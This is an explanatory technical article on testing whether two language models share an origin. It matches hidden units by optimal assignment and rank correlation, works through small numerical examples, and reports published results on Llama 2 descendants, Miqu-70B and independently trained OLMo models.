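# Comparing hidden units across two trained neural networks by optimal row matching and rank correlation

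## How the comparison works, with a small example

Unit-by-unit comparison measures how two trained neural networks relate to each other. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Many of these weights belong to hidden units, which are small repeated components between the network's input and output. The method scores every hidden unit in one network against every hidden unit in the other and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. A rank correlation then measures how close that pairing is to matching unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.

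One use of the method is tracing where a model came from. A developer who trains a network from scratch draws its starting weights at random and then adjusts them on data. A developer who fine-tunes starts from the weights of an existing trained network and trains it further. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the comparison into a statistical test for distinguishing these cases in language models, which produce text by predicting one word-piece (a token) at a time. They count two models as independent if each began from its own random draw, even if both developers used the same training data. The test needs the weights of both models, so it suits models whose developers publish them. Questions about licences, copying and misuse motivate the test.

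### Hidden units and their order

In the simplest kind of layer, the input is a list x of d numbers and the layer has h hidden units. Hidden unit j has a list of incoming weights w_j, one for each input number, and a list of outgoing weights a_j. It multiplies each input number by the corresponding incoming weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b_j, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ. The output of the layer is the sum

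a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_hσ(w_h·x + b_h),

where the dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Software stores the incoming weights of all the units in one matrix, with one row per unit, so the incoming weights of a single unit are its weight row. Many researchers write "neuron" for hidden unit. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the word for the units inside six large language models, where a single layer has between 27,648 and 32,768 of them.

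Most current language models use a more elaborate layer, the gated MLP (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a network of plain layers). According to *Prox* (2026), its most widely adopted form is SwiGLU, which the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models all use. Zhu and colleagues write the gated MLP as

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

G and U are matrices with h rows and d columns, D has d rows and h columns, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has two weight rows, one in G that produces a "gate" value and one in U that produces an "up" value. The unit applies σ to the gate value, multiplies the result by the up value, and adds its column in D, scaled by that product, to the output. In Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, d is 4,096 and h is 11,008 (*Mini-Sequence Transformer*, 2024). The 4,096 input numbers are the residual channels, the coordinates of the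 vector that the model passes from block to block. The model has 32 blocks, each with its own gated MLP.

The order of the hidden units makes no difference to what any of these layers computes. To see this for the gated MLP, write it out unit by unit. If g_i and u_i are the two weight rows of unit i and D_i is its column in D, then

f(x) = D₁σ(g₁·x)(u₁·x) + D₂σ(g₂·x)(u₂·x) + … + D_hσ(g_h·x)(u_h·x).

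The order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so moving unit 3 to position 900 leaves the network's output the same for every input, as long as the unit's gate row, up row and column of D move together. Reordering G alone would not work, because each gate value would then multiply the wrong up value. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same one-line proof for the plain layer.

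This property is called the permutation symmetry of hidden units. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. They report that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3,498 equivalent orderings, and that ResNet50, a common image network, has about 10^55,109. One layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 factorial orderings, or roughly 10^39,700.

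The index of a hidden unit therefore has no meaning of its own. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) treats a hidden layer as an unordered set for this reason. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that most measures for comparing the inner layers of networks ignore the order of the units.

A unit's index can still show which earlier unit it came from, and the test of Zhu and colleagues depends on this. Training changes the numbers in row 17 but does not move the row. If a second developer trains the finished weights further, unit 17 of the new model therefore comes from unit 17 of the old one. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that which of a network's equivalent orderings training arrives at depends only on the random seed. Two networks with separate random starts have no such tie between units with the same index, and Zhu and colleagues prove,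 under assumptions about training, that every matching is then equally likely.

### Weight rows and activation rows

There are two ways to describe a hidden unit for the purpose of comparison, and they do not have the same requirements.

The first is the weight row. It requires only the saved weights and no data, which *Model Merging* (2026) identifies as the difference between matching by weights and matching by activations. For a gated MLP, Zhu and colleagues use the rows of U. Each entry of a weight row multiplies one input coordinate, so two rows are comparable only if both networks use the same input coordinates. This holds in the first layer of an image network, where the coordinates are pixels. Ainsworth and colleagues start with this case, in which two units with equal weight rows compute the same feature, apart from their added constants.

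The condition can fail deeper in a network, where the input coordinates are the outputs of earlier layers and their order is also arbitrary. This is true, for example, of the residual channels of a transformer (the standard design for language models). Zhu and colleagues list the changes that reorder these channels throughout a Llama model, from the table of word vectors to the final output, without changing the model's outputs.

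Reordering a network's channels can change a unit's weight row without changing what the unit does. For example, a unit with weight row (3, 0) and input (1, 2) has a dot product of 3. Swapping the two channels everywhere changes the weight row to (0, 3) and the input to (2, 1). The dot product is still 3, but the old and new weight rows are orthogonal.

The second description, the activation row, avoids this problem. It lists the values that one hidden unit takes over a fixed set of inputs. Entry 40 is the unit's value on input 40 in either network, so the two networks only need to receive the same inputs in the same order. In the toy case, the activation row does not change because the dot product does not. Klabunde and colleagues base all their "representational" measures on this arrangement, with a matrix of activations for each network and identical inputs for both. For a language model,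 the inputs are tokens. Zhu and colleagues ran sequences of 4,096 random tokens through each full model and recorded the hidden values in every block. They could use random tokens because their result about p-values holds for any choice of inputs.

Comparing the weights of independently trained networks requires aligning the input coordinates as well. Ainsworth and colleagues treat this as a joint problem in which each layer has its own reordering, which affects the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, so no fast exact method is known. Their procedure holds all layers but one fixed, solves for that layer, then moves to another, repeating until nothing changes. Matching activation rows avoids this problem because each layer can be matched independently of the others.

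### Scoring every pair

With either kind of row in hand, the first step is to score every unit of network A against every unit of network B. Zhu and colleagues use cosine similarity, the dot product of two rows divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two rows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

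Dividing by the lengths makes sense because the length of a weight row is partly arbitrary. *Parameter Symmetries* shows that, for a common class of functions σ, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. In a gated MLP, the up row can be rescaled this way for any σ, because the up value enters as a plain multiplication. This rescaling doesn't affect cosine similarity. A negative factor on the up row would also leave a gated MLP's output unchanged, but it would turn a cosine of 1 into −1.

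Another weakness of cosine similarity is that rows with a large common offset get a high score whatever else they contain. For example, (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995. This effect matters in the dispute over the language models Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air.

The scores for two layers of h units form an h × h table, which contains about 121 million cosines at the width of Llama 2 7B (h = 11,008). Most are close to zero, even for related networks. If the rows were random lists of 4,096 numbers, a typical cosine would be about 0.016 in absolute value, and the highest of the 11,008 cosines in one line of the table would be around 0.06.

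### Finding the optimal matching

The next step is to choose h cells of the table, one in each row and one in each column, so that their cosines have the largest possible sum. This is the linear assignment problem, and its solution is the optimal matching. The table below gives invented cosines for two networks with five hidden units each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
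| A2 | 0.04 | 0.88 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| A3 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| A4 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| A5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Taking the highest cosine in each row, without solving the assignment problem, does not give a one-to-one pairing here. It works for A1, A2 and A3, but A4 and A5 both have their highest cosine with B5, which leaves B4 unpaired. *Towards Deep Learning-Based Linear Assignment Problem Solvers for Multi-Object Tracking* (Chu, Tran and Do, 2026) describes the same collision when a program chooses row by row.

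A second shortcut is greedy matching, which repeatedly pairs the two units with the highest cosine left in the table and crosses out their row and column. This does give a one-to-one pairing. But it pairs A5 with B5, at 0.85, before it pairs A4, which leaves only B4 for A4, at 0.30. The total is 3.85. Pairing A4 with B5 and A5 with B4 instead raises the total to 4.20. The difference matters later because the greedy matching is the identity map, which pairs each unit with the unit of the same index, and the optimal matching is not.

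With five units, a computer can try all 120 pairings, but with 11,008 units there are far too many to try. The best-known exact algorithm for this problem is the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. It assigns a number to each row and each column of the table, so that the row number plus the column number is at least the cosine in every cell. The sum of all these numbers is then an upper bound on the total of any matching. If a matching uses only cells where the two numbers add up to exactly the cosine, its total equals that bound, so it is optimal. The algorithm adjusts the numbers and the matching in turn until it finds such a matching. *Constructively Embedding Quantum Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) gives the same argument for minimizing a total, where the sum is a lower bound.

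The five-unit table is small enough to check by hand. If the rows get the numbers 0.92, 0.88, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.70, column B5 gets 0.15, and the other columns get 0, then every cell satisfies the condition. For A5 and B5, for instance, 0.70 + 0.15 is exactly 0.85. The numbers add up to 4.20, so no pairing can have a higher total than the one with A4 and A5 crossed over.

Chu and colleagues note that the Hungarian method and the closely related shortest-augmenting-path methods need a number of steps that grows as the cube of h. For 11,008 units that is on the order of 1.3 trillion steps, which is heavy but feasible, and doubling the width of a layer multiplies the work by eight. Running time also depends heavily on the implementation. On random tables with up to 64 rows and columns, Chu and colleagues timed an optimised C++ version at 33 microseconds and a plain Python version at 42,500. They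 also trained three neural networks to predict the optimal matching directly. The most accurate chose the right column for 74% of the rows, and all three were slower than the C++ program. For a test that depends on which units are matched, there seems little reason to accept an approximate matching.

Zhu and colleagues use an exact algorithm by Lyle Ramshaw and Robert Tarjan. Readers can repeat the calculation with linear_sum_assignment, a function in the free scientific Python library SciPy. The function minimises by default, and it is easy to forget to set the option to maximise when working with similarities. It also accepts tables with unequal numbers of rows and columns.

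An assignment algorithm returns a matching for any table, even one of pure noise, so the existence of a matching is not evidence that two networks are related. The things to check are how similar the paired units are and where each unit sits in its network.

### From a matching to a p-value

The statistic of Zhu and colleagues uses only where the paired units sit. Write the matching as a list in which the first entry is the index of B's partner for A1, the second entry the index of the partner for A2, and so on. The five-unit table gives (1, 2, 3, 5, 4). The identity map is (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Spearman's rank correlation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904 for comparing two rankings of the same things, measures how well the two lists agree:

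r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)).

Here d is the difference between the index of a unit in A and the index of its partner in B, and the sum runs over all h pairs. If the matching were random, Σd² would on average be h(h² − 1)/6, so r is 1 minus the ratio of the observed Σd² to this average. The value of r is 1 for the identity map, about 0 for a random matching, and −1 if the matching reverses the order of the units.

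Once the units are matched, r depends only on the matching, not on the cosines themselves. Dividing every entry of the five-unit table by ten leaves the optimal matching and r unchanged, but the matched similarity, which is the average cosine of the paired units, falls from 0.84 to 0.084. A value of r near 1 therefore shows that the pattern of similarity follows the units' numbering, but not that the paired units are close in absolute terms.

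The last step turns r into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two models are independent. Zhu and colleagues first compute

t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²))

and then look up the probability that a variable with Student's t distribution, with h − 2 degrees of freedom, exceeds t. Student's t is a standard bell-shaped distribution that is close to the normal curve when h is large. The p-value is one-sided: only large positive values of r count as evidence against independence, since a shared origin should pull the matching towards the identity map and not towards the reverse order.

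### Two five-unit examples

The examples here are original calculations using Zhu and colleagues' formulas. The first uses the matching (1, 2, 3, 5, 4) from the table of cosines. Three units are in place and the other two are each off by one position, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2. With h = 5, h(h² − 1) = 120, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

For the second example, suppose another pair of networks gives the matching (5, 2, 3, 4, 1). Again three units are in place and two are swapped, this time units 1 and 5, each four positions from its original place. Σd² is 16 + 16 = 32, and r = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6.

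| Matching | Units in place | Σd² | r | t | p-value from t | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 5, 4) | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.58 | 0.019 | 5/120 ≈ 0.042 |
| (5, 2, 3, 4, 1) | 3 | 32 | −0.6 | −1.30 | 0.86 | 106/120 ≈ 0.88 |

With so few units, we can find the exact p-value by counting. Under independence, all 120 matchings are equally likely. Five of them have an r of 0.9 or more, namely the identity map and the four matchings that swap two neighbours, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.042. The t distribution gives 0.019, which makes the evidence look considerably stronger than it is. The approximation breaks down for the identity map, because 1 − r² is zero and t is infinite, giving a p-value of 0. The exact value is 1/120, or about 0.008, the smallest possible with five units. The error in the middle of the distribution shrinks as h grows, and with thousands of units the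 choice of calculation makes no practical difference to whether a result counts as significant.

Both matchings leave three units in place and swap the other two. The rank correlation is 0.9 in one example and −0.6 in the other only because the swapped units are different distances apart in the numbering. These distances mean nothing in the network, and the problem persists in larger examples.

Renumbering the units makes this precise. If we exchange the labels of units 1 and 4 in both networks of the second pair, moving the weights along with the labels, each network still computes the same function and every unit keeps its partner. But the two units that the matching swaps are now labeled 4 and 5, so the matching becomes (1, 2, 3, 5, 4) and r rises from −0.6 to 0.9. There are ten ways to swap one pair among five units, and their r values range from −0.6 to 0.9, with an average of 0.5.

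The p-value is still valid. If every matching is equally likely under independence, then any statistic computed from the matching has a known distribution. The statistician can choose any such statistic, but the choice affects how often the test detects a real relation.

### Counting the units in place

An alternative is to count the units that the matching leaves in place. Renumbering both networks in the same way does not change this count, so it is three in both five-unit examples. Of the 120 possible matchings, eleven (the identity map and the ten single swaps) leave at least three units in place, so the exact p-value for both examples is 11/120, or about 0.092.

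In a large layer the two statistics can differ enormously. Suppose that a share f of the units stays in place, spread evenly over the numbering, and that the rest scatter at random. The units in place contribute nothing to Σd². For a scattered unit, both its own index and its partner's are in effect random draws from 1 to h. Each has a variance of (h² − 1)/12, so the expected square of their difference is twice that, (h² − 1)/6. There are (1 − f)h scattered units, which gives

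Σd² ≈ (1 − f)h(h² − 1)/6.

Substituting this into Spearman's formula gives r ≈ 1 − (1 − f) = f, so the rank correlation is roughly the share of units still in place.

Llama 2 7B has width h = 11,008. If f = 0.05, then r is about 0.05 and t is about 5.3, which gives a p-value near 8 in 100 million. That is convincing by most standards, but counting the units left in place gives a far smaller probability. The matching leaves about 550 units in place, while a random matching leaves one on average, whatever the value of h. The probability that a random matching leaves k or more units in place is at most 1/k!, which is around 10^−1,270 for k = 550.

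At f = 0.01, the rank correlation does not detect the relation. The expected t is about 1.05, with a p-value of about 0.15, which is too weak to count as evidence. Yet about 110 units are in place, and the probability of that under independence is at most 10^−178. These figures are also original calculations for an idealised layer, not measurements on real models. They show that the rank correlation has little power when only a small part of a layer keeps its original order.

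The rank correlation does better than the count when the change between two networks has moved units along the numbering in an orderly way, because index distances then carry information. Suppose someone moves the first unit of a layer to the end, so that every other unit slides up by one. The count of units matched to their own index falls to zero, but the rank correlation barely changes: Σd² is h(h − 1), so r is 1 − 6/(h + 1), or 0.9995 for 11,008 units. Ordinary training leaves each unit where it was, so it does not produce such shifts. If a fine-tuned model has stayed close enough to its parent for almost every unit to match its own index, either statistic will easily detect the relation.

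## Llama 2 and its fine-tuned descendants

Llama 2 is a family of language models whose weights Meta published in 2023. Other developers soon fine-tuned it for chat, programming and mathematics, and many stated which model they had started from. Several groups also trained models of the same shape from scratch. These models are useful for testing whether hidden units keep their positions during fine-tuning, because the developers' documentation shows whether the two models in each pair are related. Zhu and colleagues ran their test on 21 of these models.

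### What counts as independent

Zhu and colleagues test the hypothesis that the weights of two models are statistically independent. They write a finished model as θ = A(θ⁰), where θ⁰ is the random starting weights and A is everything that happened afterwards, including the choice and order of training data, every design decision and the randomness during training. They treat only θ⁰ as random. If two developers draw their starting weights independently, each finished model is a fixed function of its own draw, so the two models are also independent.

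Two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from separate random initializations are independent. A fine-tuned model and its parent are dependent, as are two models that different developers fine-tuned from a common ancestor.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent if the student had its own random initialization, even though the teacher's outputs affect the student's weights and so make the two sets of weights statistically dependent. The p-values remain valid because the teacher's outputs would be the same if its hidden units were in any other order. A student that learns only from those outputs therefore cannot pick up the order.

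This test therefore can't help a company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model, and neither can other methods that use only the weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a public tool for tracing the ancestry of models. The tool's verdicts exclude distillation because it can't be seen in the weights.

### Why every matching is equally likely

Computing a p-value requires knowing how the matching behaves when two models are independent. Developers normally draw the starting weights of every hidden unit in a layer from the same distribution, so the same units in any other order would have been equally likely.

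Training also has to treat the units alike. If π is a reordering of the units, the requirement is

π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰)).

The condition is that training a network and then reordering its units gives the same result as reordering them first and then training. Plain gradient descent meets this condition. At each step, it subtracts from every weight a multiple of that weight's gradient, the rate at which the error changes with the weight. A reordered network computes the same function, so its gradients are the same numbers in the new order, and after each step the two networks still differ only in the order of their units. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients. It meets the condition too, because those averages are reordered along with the weights.

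Since θ⁰ and π(θ⁰) were equally likely at the start, the finished models θ and π(θ) are equally likely too. Reordering the first model's units moves the rows of the table of cosines without changing the cosines, so every unit keeps its partner and only the order of the list changes. If the second model is independent of the first, all h! matchings are therefore equally likely. The matching would still be a random permutation even if the two models learned almost the same features and their matched similarity was high.

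The condition on training can fail. Zhu and colleagues give the contrived example of a developer who sets a different learning rate for each unit according to its index. A more realistic problem is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step. Once those choices count as a fixed part of A, A no longer treats the units equally. Zhu and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by requiring only that the two orders of operation give the same distribution of finished models. They also note that language model developers have largely stopped using dropout.

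Only one of the two models has to meet these assumptions. The theorem requires only that the second model be independent of the first, however it was made. A developer who knows how its own model was made can therefore test another developer's model without trusting that developer's account of it, and an unusual training method used for the other model cannot cause a false alarm.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can hide its origin by shuffling its hidden units, which makes the p-value look like that of an independent model. A large p-value is therefore evidence of independence only if nobody has reordered the units, but a small one is still strong evidence of a shared origin.

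### Testing by random reordering

The same symmetry provides p-values for similarity measures other than rank correlation. Zhu and colleagues' procedure, PERMTEST, computes any chosen similarity measure for the original pair of models. It then randomly reorders the first model's hidden units T times and compares each reordered copy with the second model using the same measure. If the models are independent, the original order is one more random order, so the original score is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 scores. The p-value is the share of the T + 1 scores that are at least as high as the original, with ties broken at random.

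The procedure requires no retraining, but it is slow because small p-values require many reorderings. With T reorderings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), which occurs when the original pair scores higher than every reordered copy. With 99 reorderings, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however strong the relation. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 reorderings, each followed by a new comparison of about seven billion weights. The rank correlation needs only one matching per layer because its distribution for independent models is known in advance.

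The paper's pseudocode for PERMTEST mistakenly returns 0 when the original pair scores higher than every copy. The theorem and the reported results both use 1/(T + 1) in this case.

### Combining 32 layers

Each of the 32 blocks in a 7B model yields its own matching and its own p-value. Zhu and colleagues combine them with a standard technique that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It adds up the logarithms:

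X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₃₂).

If the models are independent, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum X follows one with 64 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 64. The combined p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 64 degrees of freedom exceeds the observed X.

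Combining p-values across layers can greatly strengthen the evidence. If every layer gives a p-value of 0.1, which is unremarkable on its own, then X is about 147 and the combined p-value is about 1.6 × 10^−8.

Fisher's method is valid only if the separate p-values are independent, which Zhu and colleagues prove for independent models. The units of block 5 can be reordered without changing block 20, and random initialization makes every combination of orders equally likely, so the matching in one block carries no information about the matching in another. This would not hold for parts of a transformer that use the same residual channels, such as the word embedding table and the attention matrices. When Zhu and colleagues tested such matrices in a different pair of models, they did not combine the p-values.

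### Results for the 21 models

The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are dependent and 141 independent according to the public documentation. Twelve of the models belong to the Llama 2 family, and the other nine have no connection to it. (The paper puts the number of separate families at six, but no division of 21 models into six families gives exactly 69 related pairs. Seven families would fit: Llama 2's twelve models, three pairs and three single models. The discrepancy does not affect the p-values.)

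Zhu and colleagues ran three tests on every pair. The first compared up-projection weights, the rows of U, and the second compared activation rows. Both computed the rank correlation in each block and combined the results across blocks with Fisher's method. The third used PERMTEST with T = 99 on the Euclidean distance between the two models' weights, summed over layers. For comparison, they also measured how far apart the models' outputs were. The table gives their results for eight models against Llama 2 7B.

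| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Weight rows, p | Activation rows, p | Distance with PERMTEST, p | Output divergence (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the first Llama) | no | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.98 | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | no | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.63 | −10.40 |
| Amber | no | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.75 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | no | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.26 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | yes | floor | floor | 0.01 | −10.87 |
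| Code Llama 7B | yes | floor | floor | 0.01 | −10.62 |
| Llemma 7B | yes | floor | floor | 0.01 | −10.24 |
| Orca 2 7B | yes | floor | floor | 0.01 | −10.34 |

"Floor" means 2.2 × 10^−308, roughly the smallest positive number a computer can store at full precision in the usual 64-bit format. The p-values of all 69 dependent pairs reached it on both weight rows and activation rows. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

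Versions 1.1 and 1.5 of the chat model Vicuna come from the same developer, but version 1.1 descends from the first Llama and version 1.5 from Llama 2. The test easily distinguishes them. OpenLLaMA is another useful comparison because its developers copied Llama's architecture but trained the weights themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir include it in their reference database as a deliberately hard case.

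The distance test also gives the right answer for every pair in the table, but its p-values cannot go below 0.01, which is a problem when screening many models. An independent pair has a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01, so one or two of 141 independent pairs should reach that value by chance, and their p-values would look the same as those of fine-tuned descendants. With the rank correlation, an investigator can set the threshold at one in a billion and still catch all 69 dependent pairs.

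The combined p-value can reach the floor of 10^−308 even if most units have moved. In an original calculation with the idealised layer described earlier, only 6.5% of the units in each layer keep their positions and the rest scatter at random. The p-value for a single layer is then about 4 × 10^−12, and Fisher's method brings the combined value for 32 layers down to the floor. One layer that kept most of its units in place could also bring the combined value to the floor by itself. The rank correlations for individual layers, or better still the number of units in place, would show much more clearly how much order survives.

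Confidence in the result also depends on the documentation against which the test was checked, because developers can leave out or misstate a model's parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, have no documented parent. For the 21 models, though, the documentation and the test agree on every pair, and errors in the documentation seem unlikely to produce such agreement by chance.

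The version Zhu and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 changes none of these results. They moved the proofs to an appendix and added that the text for the output comparison came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This version gives the number of reorderings as 100 in one place and 99 in another, but the difference doesn't matter because 1/101 also rounds to 0.01.

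### Llemma and Miqu

Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest test case among the fine-tuned models in the set. Its developers built it on Code Llama, which Meta had built on Llama 2. Over the two stages, the weights were trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used in the original training of Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues found that the comparison with Llama 2 still reached the floor on both kinds of row. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less data, so the amount of further training is unlikely to hide a model's parent in practice.

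Miqu-70B is a case where the origin mattered to people outside research. It was a leaked model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. Zhu and colleagues compared the weight rows of Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model, with those of three other models of the same shape:

| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | p-value |
|---|---|
| Miqu-70B | floor |
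| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | 0.539 |

Llama 3.1 70B serves as a control. Meta made both Llama models with the same architecture, yet the p-value for this pair gives no evidence of a shared starting point. The low p-value for Miqu therefore cannot come from the architecture alone.

### Why fine-tuned units stay in place

Training does not reorder rows, so the matching can pair a unit with a different one only if the unit's row changes so much that it resembles another unit's old row as closely as its own.

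In a space of 4,096 dimensions, fine-tuning would have to change a weight row enormously before the row no longer matched its original. If fine-tuning adds a change at right angles to the row and of the same length, the cosine between the old and new rows is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the change is five times as long as the row, the cosine falls to 1/√26, or about 0.20. That is still well above the 0.06 or so that the best chance match among random rows reaches, so the new row would almost certainly still be matched to the old one. Real weight rows are not random, and some resemble each other more than chance would suggest, but the gap between 0.06 and 0.20 is wide.

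Actual fine-tuning seems to stay well within that limit. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research that found the directions of a model's weights barely change when developers train it on example answers or human ratings. They put the cosine between fine-tuned models with a common base at 0.99 or more. In their own check, they compared Mistral 7B with a copy compressed by rounding its weights to about four bits each. The cosine was 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. These cosines are calculated from weights at identical positions, without any matching, so they would fall sharply if someone reordered the units. The high cosines for ordinary descendants explain why their optimal matching is so close to the identity map.

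### Why outputs and raw distances separate the pairs poorly

A simpler approach is to run both models on the same text and compare their predictions. Zhu and colleagues did this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is 0 for identical predictions, and the table lists its logarithm, so more negative values mean more similar predictions.

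By this measure, the first Llama, an independent model, is closer to Llama 2 than any of the four descendants in the table. Llemma is further away than three of the four independent models. Outputs mostly reflect what a model has learned, so two general-purpose models trained on large amounts of ordinary text tend to make similar predictions about Wikipedia articles. Training on mathematics makes a model's predictions less like its parent's but leaves its units in the same positions.

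Outputs can still contain traces of descent. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, observe that the outputs of derived models remain significantly similar to those of their parents, and they detect this similarity by running many statistical tests together. Their method is practical because it needs only query access to the models. Zhu and colleagues point out that such methods have weaker theoretical guarantees and do not give exact p-values. The weak point seems to be using one raw divergence as the criterion.

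An earlier study by Jiashu Xu and colleagues concluded that raw distance between weights is also an unreliable sign of origin, because some related pairs of models are further apart than some independent ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the same distance works well when used in PERMTEST, and suggest that the reordering puts the distances on a common scale.

Some algebra shows how this could happen. If a and b are the weights of two models written as long lists, then

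‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b.

The first two terms depend only on how large each model's weights are, not on whether the models are related. Reordering one model's units changes only the dot product.

Raw distance can make an independent pair of models look closer than a related pair. In an invented example, each list in the independent pair has length 0.5 and the dot product is 0, so the distance is 0.71. Each list in the related pair has length 1 and the cosine is 0.7, so the distance is 0.77. Shuffling the units of one model in each pair raises the related pair's distance to about 1.41, because its dot product falls to nearly 0, but leaves the independent pair's distance near 0.71. PERMTEST compares each pair only with shuffled versions of itself, so the overall size of the weights doesn't matter.

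### Parent, child or sibling

A p-value at the floor establishes that two models share an origin, but not which came first, because the rank correlation is the same in both directions. If the calculation pairs unit 3 of model A with unit 8 of model B, swapping the models doesn't change that pairing, and the squared difference between the indices is 25 either way.

The p-value also doesn't distinguish sibling models from a parent and its child. Vicuna v1.5 and Orca 2 both descend from Llama 2 but not from each other, and their p-value is at the minimum, like all the others. Most of the 69 dependent pairs are pairs of fine-tuned models. Zhu and colleagues list the inability to tell these relationships apart as a limitation, and they leave reconstructing a full family tree, such as inferring that Llemma comes directly from Code Llama, to future research.

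The direction of derivation between Llama 2 and Miqu is clear only because Llama 2 was already public when Miqu leaked. Without such outside evidence, an investigator could not rule out that both models came from a third one. Bin Adil and Aamir build some of this outside knowledge into their tool by comparing each suspect model with a reference collection of known base models. In a test on 15 real models with well-documented origins, the tool named the right parent for all 13 that had one among the eight candidates. When two candidates are close relatives, as with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B, it can report a tie. Bin Adil and Aamir word every positive verdict as weights being "statistically consistent with derivation" from a given model, because they consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make.

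Researchers have more recently tried to tell the descendants of one base model apart. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models and sorted them into three groups: those of independent origin, those from the same series but of different sizes, and those with a shared base. To calculate their main score, they take the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer and correlate the resulting lists between two models. Within the shared-base group, they compare the main directions of the weight matrices to detect differences in the amount of fine-tuning data and the training method. This goes further than the test of Zhu and colleagues, but it also measures something different. Chen and colleagues count Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B as close relatives because they come from the same series, but the two would be independent under the definition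 used for the Llama models if each had its own random initialization.

The p-value also does not show how much a model's behaviour has changed. Nous-Hermes and Llemma, both descendants of Llama 2, have the same p-value, but their outputs differ from Llama 2's by different amounts. Nous-Hermes has a log output divergence of −12.10, the lowest that Zhu and colleagues list for any separately trained or fine-tuned model, while Llemma's is −10.24. If these are natural logarithms, Llemma's divergence is more than six times that of Nous-Hermes.

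## Two models trained on the same data from different random starts

Most of the independent Llama-style pairs came from different developers with different training data, so they do not show whether shared data alone could cause a false alarm. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained their own pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, Dolma v1.7. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data.

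### The two OLMo models

Zhu and colleagues compared the two models at four points in training. They used the three tests from the Llama experiment and a fourth, the two-matching test, which checks whether matching the units by gate values agrees with matching them by up values. This test does not use the identity map, so it suits models whose units someone may have reordered.

| Training tokens | Weight rows, p | Activation rows, p | Distance with PERMTEST, p | Two-matching test, p | Output divergence (log) |
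|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 | 0.809 | −11.81 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 | 0.443 | −11.05 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 | 0.343 | −11.28 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.027 | −11.03 |

One of the 16 p-values, 0.027, is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but one value that low among 16 is unremarkable. For independent models, each p-value has a 2.7% chance of being 0.027 or lower, so the expected number among 16 is 0.43. If the 16 values were also independent of each other, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.973^16, or about 35%.

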